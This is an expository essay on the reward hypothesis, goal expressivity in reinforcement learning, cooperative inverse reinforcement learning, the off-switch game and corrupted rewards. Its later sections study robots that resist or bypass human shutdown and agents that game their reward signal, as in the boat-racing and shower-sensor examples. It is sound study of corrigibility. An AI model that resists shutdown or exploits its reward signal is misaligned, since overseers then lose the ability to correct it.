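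An agent can't always learn the effects of a policy by experimenting. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals only as a rare, random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may not hold it against the applicant, so the experiment may turn out well. But the applicant would not get the job with a policy of stealing regularly.

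They also describe a card game in which committing to a policy helps. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability x that it is high. Alice loses x² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents per game.

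An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card, because she would have committed to this before the draw. Demski and Garrabrant think updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An agent that later thinks of new possibilities can't rely on a plan made before it knew about them.

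## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated in 2004, every goal comes down to maximising a number. In Newcomb's problem, that number can be the money a person wins. The hypothesis also covers goals other than getting money, such as keeping a promise, treating two children fairly or staying out of debt at any cost.

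Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine Sutton's wording phrase by phrase. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" "can be well thought of ..." maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number at each step.

The reward hypothesis could mean that having a goal simply is maximising some expected sum of rewards. It could mean that, whatever goals are, each has a reward function that ranks ways of behaving as someone with that goal would. Or "well thought of" might mean only that it is useful to treat goals as rewards. A single goal that no reward can express would refute the first two claims, but treating goals as rewards could still be useful. Rewards might also express every goal without being what anyone wants, for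 example if they are only evidence of what has value, as de Font-Reaulx proposes.

### A goal that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test whether every task can be expressed as a reward. They imagine a designer who must convey a task to an agent by choosing a reward function. In the simplest case, the task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. The reward must be Markov, so it can depend on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier.

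A goal is easy to write as a reward if only one policy is acceptable. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 whenever it doesn't. Writing a reward becomes harder when two policies are acceptable.

Suppose that morning and evening alternate whatever the agent does, and that the agent has either tea or coffee each time. Its goal is variety, so the evening drink should differ from the morning one. There are four deterministic policies. Tea then coffee and coffee then tea are good, while tea both times and coffee both times are bad. Since the agent's choices don't affect which state comes next, the value of each policy is the sum of a morning part M and an evening part E:

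V(tea, coffee) = M(tea) + E(coffee)

Here M(tea) is the discounted sum of the rewards for tea every morning, and E(coffee) is the same for coffee every evening. The other three values split up in the same way, so

V(tea, coffee) + V(coffee, tea) = V(tea, tea) + V(coffee, coffee)

because both sides contain M(tea), M(coffee), E(tea) and E(coffee) once each. If both good policies were worth more than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No Markov reward can therefore rank them correctly. A reward for morning tea and evening coffee, for instance, makes one good policy the best of the four and the other good policy the worst.

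Abel and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove a theorem about three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of finite sequences of states and actions. Each kind includes tasks that, in some environments, no Markov reward function can express. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

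Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help either. In any MDP, one can make a policy optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without its value ever falling. So if all the acceptable policies are better than all the others, one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The two good drinking policies differ in both states, and changing the action in just one state always produces a bad policy.

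In some cases it helps to let acceptable policies differ in value, as long as they all rank above the unacceptable ones. Suppose anything is acceptable except coffee twice a day. If the three acceptable policies have equal values, the equation above forces the fourth to have that value too. But a reward of 1 per cup of tea puts all three above the fourth, with tea twice a day at the top. The designer can use this reward if it doesn't matter that the agent will end up drinking only tea.

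Such failures also occur in randomly generated environments. Abel and colleagues tested small ones, typically with four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used linear programming to check whether any reward function expressed each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The same method quickly finds a suitable reward function when one exists.

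### Moving the goal into the state

The obstacle disappears if the evening state records what the agent drank that morning. The model then has three states, which are morning, evening after tea and evening after coffee. The reward is 1 for having the other drink in the evening and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, both good policies have a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, and both bad ones have a value of 0. The proof fails for this enlarged model because the value of an evening drink now depends on the morning's choice.

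A defender of the hypothesis can say that this answers the objection. Sutton's wording doesn't mention a fixed list of states, and modellers routinely add whatever part of the past still matters, such as a ball's velocity. But velocity belongs in the state because the ball's future depends on it. The drinker's future doesn't depend on the morning's drink, so the only reason to record it is that somebody cares about variety. Recording it therefore moves part of the goal from the reward function into the state. Abel and colleagues deliberately keep the state space fixed and ask whether anyone who wants rewards to depend on history must also change the state space.

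Letting the state include the whole history seems to rescue the claim that every goal can be written as a reward, but to leave it with little content. Any preference between lotteries over histories that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms then has a reward function. At each step, the designer gives the agent a reward equal to the increase in the utility of the history so far. As Bowling and colleagues observe, this makes the hypothesis trivially true. But computing the reward may require a complete memory of everything that has happened, so the interesting question is which goals can be written as rewards without that memory.

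### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues answer this question with a theorem. They take a goal to be a preference between lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, the lottery over histories it produces is always preferred. They also let the discount factor γ(t) depend on the transition t, where a transition is an observation followed by an action. Their version of the hypothesis therefore allows more than an ordinary MDP, which has a single γ.

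Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Together these guarantee a utility u for whole histories. The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows this utility to be split into steps. Let A and B be two histories, or lotteries over histories, and let t·A be the result of putting the transition t in front of A. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

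u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of both options may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The official version mentions only preferences. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries, one that gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and one that gives t·B with that same probability and otherwise A. When γ(t) = 1, this means that if two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't mind which of them t delays.

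Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

If we call u(t) the reward for t, this has the same form as the value recursion in an MDP. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms.

The tea and coffee goal violates the new axiom. After morning tea, evening coffee is better than evening tea, but after morning coffee, it is worse. A discount factor of zero or more can't reverse a preference in this way.

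Abel and colleagues' other counterexample fails for a different reason. In it, one policy is acceptable and another is not, although they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both produce the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal already excludes any preference between them. But people do have such preferences; most of us, for example, want friends who would be loyal under pressure, even if the pressure never comes.

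### Goals that break the other axioms

Bowling and colleagues imagine a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its preferences can violate any of the axioms, depending on how it combines these aims.

Transitivity fails if the taxi always prefers whichever of two routes is better on more counts. Suppose route A ranks first for safety, second for speed and third for energy use, route B ranks second, third and first, and route C ranks third, first and second. A beats B on safety and speed, B beats C on safety and energy use, and C beats A on speed and energy use. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the routes can represent them. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal could involve such a cycle, although a committee that votes by majority can easily produce one.

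Independence fails if the taxi must earn as much as possible while keeping its expected energy use below a limit, such as 10 units. Driving fast earns 10 and uses 12, so it is forbidden, and the taxi prefers driving slowly, which earns 5 and uses 8. Suppose each option is mixed with a 50 per cent chance of staying parked, which earns and uses nothing. On average, the fast option then earns 5 and uses 6, which is within the limit, while the slow one earns only 2.5, so the preference reverses. Independence allows a utility to be averaged over probabilities, and a limit on an expected quantity interferes with this.

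Continuity fails if safety has absolute priority and speed only breaks ties. A fast, safe trip is then best, a slow, safe trip is second, and a crash is worst. A gamble between the fast trip and the crash is worse than the slow trip if there is any chance of a crash, and better if there is none. Since no probability of a crash makes the gamble exactly as good as the slow trip, no finite number can represent how bad a crash is.

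Risk aversion is more complicated. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is to maximize the mean of the total minus c times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. The second policy scores higher when c is above 2, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and note that adding the first reward to the state solves it.

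That makes the right policy optimal but doesn't capture the whole goal, because a variance penalty also violates independence. If c = 4, a guaranteed 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0, so the agent prefers the 1. Mixing each equally with a guaranteed 0 turns the first into a coin toss that scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the second still scores 0, so the agent now prefers the second. Expected reward can't represent these preferences, however much the agent remembers. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total income is also averse to risk but satisfies the first four axioms. Its reward is the increase in the square root of its income so far, so it needs to remember only that total.

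Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive exact conditions under which a scalar Markov reward can express a multi-objective, risk-sensitive or modal task. They find that for most tasks of each kind, no such reward exists. Modal tasks concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a robot might be required to explore a building while always remaining able to return to its charger, whether or not it ever does.

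If the designer knows a building completely, penalising entry to any room with no way back might be enough to keep an agent from getting trapped. But blocking a corridor elsewhere can turn a safe room into a trap, and a reward that depends only on the room won't change to penalise entering it. Abel and colleagues prove the related result that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

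*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a 2022 paper about the same three kinds of task, presented such results as a disproof. It does refute the hypothesis if the reward has to be Markov in a state space fixed beforehand, but Sutton's statement leaves open whether the reward must meet that condition. A defender of the hypothesis could also dismiss some of the goals as irrational, since many decision theorists regard von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as requirements of rationality. That reply is harder to make about goals that violate temporal γ-indifference, because it is not irrational to want something different from what one drank this morning.

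### Must any two outcomes be comparable?

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, so it seems the least demanding of the axioms. But it rules out cases where the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values such as justice and mercy, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without the axiom in 1962.

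A standard argument against completeness uses small improvements. Suppose a judge compares a just sentence with a merciful one and thinks that neither is better. If they were equal, any slight improvement to the merciful sentence, such as saving the court an hour, would make it better than the just one. But the judge may think that neither is better even after the improvement. The original two sentences are then neither equal nor ranked, and no pair of numbers can represent this, because two numbers are always equal or ordered.

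Scoring options with several numbers can represent cases where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Suppose the just sentence scores 10 for justice and 4 for mercy, and the merciful sentence scores 4 for justice and 10 for mercy. If the judge prefers one option only when it is at least as good on both scales and better on one, the judge prefers neither sentence. Raising the merciful sentence's scores to 4.5 and 10.5 doesn't change this.

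The judge has to pass some sentence, but the choice is weak evidence that the judge ranks the options, because someone with no preference can also choose by habit or by tossing a coin. This matters more for the claim about what goals are than for engineering, since a designer who writes a reward function gives the agent an exchange rate between justice and mercy whether or not the designer believes in one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, which counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, similarly argues that a reward function can encode only goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable values.

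### Rewards as a language for goals

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to sentences, which have a syntax (their form) and a semantics (their meaning). A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward leaves all comparisons between policies unchanged. Abel and Ho conclude that rewards are syntax whose meaning is a preference between policies. Two reward functions that rank all policies alike mean the same thing, just as the active and passive versions of a sentence describe the same event.

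Reward shaping is a technique for speeding up learning with extra rewards. Suppose a runner whose goal is to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day. If nothing offsets these rewards, her best plan is to keep slowing down and improving again for ever. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues identified which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Each state s gets a potential Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If the runner's extra rewards take this form, the penalty for slipping back exactly cancels what she could gain by improving again.

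Combining two goals is also different from combining the behaviours that serve them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can reach a large piece of cheese by a detour to the left, past a blue piece, or by a detour to the right, past a pink one. Averaging the two routes would take the rat straight to the large piece, missing the other two. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route. An agent therefore needs some representation of its goals besides the behaviour they lead to.

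Rewards are only one such representation. Abel and Ho list others and rate how much each can express compared with Markov reward:

| Goal language | How it describes a goal | Rating against Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | the most reward per step in the long run | more expressive |
| Constrained | the most reward within limits on other quantities | more expressive |
| Lexicographic | several rewards in strict order of priority | more expressive |
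| Satisficing | any result that is good enough | more expressive |
| First-order logic | a description of the desired situation | equally expressive |
| Temporal logic | a condition on the whole course of events | more expressive |
| Reward programs | a program that produces the rewards | more expressive |

"More" is misleading in at least two rows, because neither average reward nor linear temporal logic can express everything that Markov rewards can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares formalisms by the rankings of policies they can produce. Average reward can't express a preference about an action the agent takes only once, because a single event makes no difference to a long-run average. A formula of linear temporal logic is either true or false of a given run, so if nothing is random, it sorts policies into two classes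 and can't rank three of them. Markov rewards can express both kinds of preference, but not some others that temporal logic can express.

The original 2021 theorem is only that some environments have tasks that no reward function can express. Abel and Ho also restate it too strongly, as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. In a world with one state and two actions, a reward function can express every set of acceptable policies.

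The comparison with language helps most with the claim about convenience. Markov rewards are popular largely because dynamic programming, the family of methods based on the Bellman equation, can efficiently compute values from them. Similarly, two descriptions with nearly the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to use. Someone who wants to eat out less will probably find it easier to plan to cook at home more, because thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

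Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates them to experience will amount to some kind of preference, and this is their main stipulation. A person who decides to run a marathon has not ranked every possible way of living, and would be unaware of most of the ranking that a reward function implies. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from the representation or from the preference.

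### Do the states already contain values?

The state includes the morning's drink only because somebody cared about variety. If values can affect the choice of states in a three-state model, the way a person divides up the world may also contain values that are missing from their rewards.

A casino game fixes the player's options, but a person planning tomorrow has to decide which questions to ask. Suppose a retired competitive swimmer no longer cares about swimming but still divides her day into the hours before and after training, and thinks of meals as light or heavy. Her rewards no longer depend on the sport, but she will choose different dinners if she asks whether a meal is light or heavy than if she asks whether it is cheap or expensive. One could say that her state space still reflects her old values, and that they still help to guide what she does.

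The natural objection is that a state space only reflects values that come from elsewhere. An engineer would give a robot that trims a hedge maze the height of the hedges, but would give a robot that finds the way out only a floor plan. In each case the engineer starts with the goal and then chooses the states that lead to the best results for the least computation. People often simplify in the same way. In Abel and Ho's example, a driver who knows all the bike paths in town ignores them when planning a route.

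But how people divide the world into states also depends on things unrelated to their current goals, such as language, habit and architecture. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which French tends to mark with a new verb. Updating all such divisions whenever one's goals change would take a lot of effort. According to this argument, if the divisions affect choices, persist for intelligible reasons and can't be derived from present rewards, they are part of how a person values things.

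If people's categories are part of their values, that would also affect how they ought to change. The swimmer would be ambivalent and could resolve this by going back to caring about training, whereas on the usual view she should change her categories to fit her new goals. Someone who picks up a brother's habit of sorting windows by how dangerous they are to birds would also gain some reason to start caring about birds.

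The argument is weakest where it infers that something is a value because it influences choices. A wrong map also influences where people go, but nobody values its mistakes. French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction than German speakers do. The argument is more convincing for the swimmer because her categories came from something she once cared about, although this may show only that they are traces of an old goal. The drinks example is clearer, since the record of the morning's drink has no function except to serve the goal.

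Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, derive states from goals. They follow the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who thought that people class different things as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. In the model, a goal is a preference between probability distributions over experiences, and a "telic state" is a class of distributions that the goal treats as equivalent. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate one. The goal then determines both how the agent describes the world and what it values, but Amir and colleagues still assume a list of possible actions and observations and a fixed model of the environment, so the goal only groups experiences that the modeller has already distinguished.

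### Is coherence a second aim?

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent without a ready-made Markov state has to construct one, and that maximising reward is not enough to explain how. Their examples include tidying a desk before starting work, writing an address in a notebook, and expert Tetris players rotating pieces on the screen more often than they need to. They think such actions serve a second principle, coherence, a good fit between the agent and its environment. In their view, coherence makes successful reward-seeking possible but is not itself a means to reward.

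Harutyunyan and colleagues agree that tidying a desk may well increase reward by helping people work, but they deny that this explains why the agent does it. The benefit of a tidy desk comes only much later, and a learner that uses the Bellman equation on incomplete states treats the effect of its preparations as noise. It might discover the benefit by luck, but not reliably.

One could also model the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An objection is that this assumes a complete description of the world independent of the agent, whereas a desk is tidy for a particular person. Another suggestion is to penalise the agent for the effort of thinking, so that using a notebook becomes the better option. The objection here is that this replaces one hard optimisation problem with another and may lead to an infinite regress.

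To express coherence, they propose that an agent's features φ, which describe how the environment appears to it, and its weights w, which describe what it values, should be complex numbers. Each then has a size and an angle, and if the angles differ by d, their product is

|w| · |φ| · (cos d + i sin d)

The real part is the value the agent maximises, and the imaginary part represents unresolved confusion. If both sizes are 1 and the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part is about 0.87. Aligning the angles raises the real part to 1 and reduces the imaginary part to 0, so resolving confusion increases value without more reward.

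Harutyunyan and colleagues are arguing against the claim, made by David Silver, Sutton and others in 2021, that reward maximisation is enough to produce intelligence, and not against Sutton's earlier claim about goals. Even against the 2021 claim, the argument from learning shows only that useful preparations are hard to discover with a certain method, not that they have a separate purpose. The agent in the tiger problem also gives up some reward to listen before it opens a door, and expected reward explains this completely. A defender of reward could add that the new agent still maximises a real number, the real part of its value. Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the algorithms to later work and report no experiments, so nobody knows yet whether an agent built this way would learn useful preparations any sooner.

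## An agent that is unsure what it wants

An agent in a standard MDP may have to learn how to get reward, but it can't wonder what it wants, because the modeller has already given it a reward function. A person who is unhappy at work, however, may not know whether they want a different job or a quieter life.

A modeller can represent an agent that is unsure what it wants by making the reward depend on a hidden parameter θ, so that R(s, a) becomes R(s, a; θ), and giving the agent only a probability distribution over θ. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an MDP agent can always replace its uncertain rewards with their average, unless something it observes is evidence about θ. Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and an agent that can never find out more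 should treat it like an act that is certainly worth 2.8.

### Learning what somebody else wants

In the best-known model with a hidden θ, the agent learns about θ from a person's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually by assuming that they act optimally. But a robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would have the wrong goal. For example, after watching a person make coffee every morning, it would want coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

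Their model is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. Only the person observes the parameter θ, which never changes. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both know the initial probability of each value of θ.

Because the players share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In one example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that sees this learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she has little preference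 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items, and the robot's items are worth 3.2 more. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people never give up reward in order to teach.

The game reduces to a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value of θ. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The POMDP is still hard to solve because each action has to specify what the person would do under every possible θ, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also works without assuming that she is rational.

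The robot knows that it wants to serve the human but has to find out what that involves. The model describes how the robot can learn this, but it assumes that the human already knows her own preferences, θ, perfectly.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game applies the same idea to a single decision. The robot can act at once without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. If the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, the options compare as follows.

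| The robot's choice | If the act is worth +10 | If the act is worth −8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who knows | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 3.2 more than acting, because the person prevents the loss of 8 in the 40 per cent of cases where it would occur. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person who knows the act's value is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The robot lets the person press the switch because she presses it only when the act would be harmful, not because it was built to defer. Her choice is useful information, like the noise behind the door in the tiger problem. If lightning operated the switch instead, with probability 1/2, waiting would be worth only 1.4.

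Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whichever kind of act the robot proposes. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 only if e is below about 0.35.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She lets an act worth U proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 5, she wrongly blocks the good act 12 per cent of the time and wrongly permits the bad one 17 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth about 4.7. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every possible belief and every pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

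### When the robot stops deferring

The wish to defer fades as the robot becomes more certain. If it thinks the act is good with probability p, and p is high enough for acting to be better than switching off, it defers only while

e < 8(1 − p) / (8 + 2p)

The limit is about 0.35 at p = 0.6, 0.08 at p = 0.9 and 0.008 at p = 0.99. A robot that is completely sure will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in a different version of the game, a robot facing a fallible person keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

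A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. A designer who makes a robot safer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful, and in their simulations the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also admit that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

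According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether relying on uncertainty in this way is a strength or a flaw. The question matters most when the robot is overconfident. Suppose the robot believes that p is 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.82 and deferring 9.40, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2.8 and deferring 5.54.

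Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a robot can be unsure about θ and still ignore the person. In his example, a safe act is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot thinks the risky act is worth either 2 or 54, so whatever θ is, it prefers the risky act to both the safe act and shutting down. Nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. Averaged over all robots, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

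The theorem about deferring doesn't help here, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's utility are correct. Carey considers several repairs:

- Programming the robot to obey every shutdown instruction works, but only if a faulty robot can't avoid the situations in which the person can give one.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly.
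- A reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected removes its reason to resist. But if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts, the robot avoids it.

Carey concludes that designers should look for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that one small module is correct. A defender of the off-switch game could reply that the robot should also be uncertain whether its programmers typed its code correctly. Carey answers that no robot can reason about everything that might be wrong with it.

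Deferring can be the wrong choice even if nobody has made an error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and the utility of running the code in each is as follows.

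| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Together they average 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields 1 on average and modern code 2.5, so they average 1.75 overall. This is the best they can do, and the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2.

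Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if its observations add nothing to the person's, and never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. Giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, never lowers the best expected payoff, but it can make the assistant defer less often. The original theorem therefore depends on the person knowing more than the robot, and a robot's doubt about its goal is not enough to make it defer.

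### Rewards that mislead

An agent can also learn about its true reward from the reward signal itself, as long as the two are separate. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define a corrupt reward MDP, which adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. In state s, the agent observes

R_observed(s) = C(s, R_true(s))

and its task is to maximise the true reward. They mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score while it lost every race. They also imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

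Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no robot, however clever, can tell that the shower's reward is false. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.5 in the kitchen. In one possible world, the shower is really worth 0 and the kitchen 1. In another, the shower is really worth 1 and the kitchen 0, but the corruption differs too, so the robot observes the same numbers. Any policy therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100. In one of them it gets at most 50, when it could have had 100. The worst possible policy loses 100, so no policy is guaranteed to lose less than half as much as the worst one.

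The same argument works for every environment if all reward and corruption functions are possible. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the observed reward then has no connection with the true one. It is more troubling that an agent can do badly even when it knows a good deal about the corruption. In their example, at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The agent treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can still lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1, as much as an agent that just maximises the observed reward. The state that looks best to it may be corrupt, and staying there gives it no new information. This is a worst case, and the agent is doing as well as it can given its prior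 beliefs.

The solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can discover a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote, or by observing it from one state that it knows to be safe. People probably do something similar. Someone who thinks late at night that another hour of scrolling on their phone is worthwhile can judge it again at breakfast or ask a friend. A robot that learns by watching a person's choices, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also gets decoupled feedback, though it may systematically misread the person.

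### Reward signals as evidence about value

De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism about reward applies this separation to people and other animals. It starts with a puzzle about what in us corresponds to the reward function. The answer should be simple enough to match our innate signals, such as those from food and injury, but it should also be what we are ultimately trying to get. If we want the innate signals themselves, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If we instead want sophisticated things, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish, we must have learned to want them, but learning already requires something to aim at.

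If the signals are only evidence about basic value, which θ fixes, the agent can update its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule and value each option by averaging over those beliefs. Simpler methods work too. In temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate for a state towards the reward signal it receives plus its estimate for the next state. With a separate estimate for every state, this converges on the right values if the signal equals basic value on average at each step.

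This condition excludes systematic corruption, so the theory doesn't contradict the results about corrupt rewards, but those results limit the theory. An evidentialist agent avoids only the misleading signals that it has some way to recognise.

People can also get evidence from reasoning, however. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. Without taking a bite, they have learned something about the value of eating it, so reasoning can work as a kind of decoupled feedback.

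In a forum comment under the name paul dfr, he adds that uncertainty about one's own values is a reason to avoid irreversible acts, and this reason can be strong. If the act in the off-switch game, worth +10 or −8, can't be undone, doing it now has an expected value of 2.8, while waiting to learn its value first has an expected value of 6. Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than 3.2. Here the agent's own later evidence plays the role that the person played in the game.

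### Finding out and making up one's mind

All these models treat learning what one wants as learning a fact. The philosopher Richard Moran thinks this leaves out the most important part of self-knowledge. In *Authority and Estrangement*, he argues that a person relates to their own mind as an agent, not only as a spectator. Someone who doesn't know how they feel about a friend's success may be trying to identify a feeling they already have, which Moran calls a theoretical question, or deciding what to feel, which he calls a deliberative one.

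People usually answer deliberative questions by thinking about the world. To say whether they believe it is raining, they look out of the window, and to say whether they want a job, they consider whether it is worth having. This sometimes fails, as when a person infers from their own behaviour that they envy a friend but sees nothing to envy. They have learned a fact about themselves, but the envy doesn't respond to their reasons, and on Moran's view no further evidence about themselves would make up for that. He doesn't mean that people can want whatever they choose. A fear, for example, may persist after someone has concluded there is nothing to be afraid of.

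The hidden-parameter models are purely theoretical in Moran's sense if θ is what the agent wants, since θ stays the same whatever the agent concludes about it. But one could instead identify the agent's wants with its current estimates of value. θ would then make those estimates right or wrong, as the weather does for beliefs about rain. The agent would make up its mind by forming an estimate, and would do so by considering the doughnut instead of itself. On this reading, evidentialism is closer to Moran's view than it looks.

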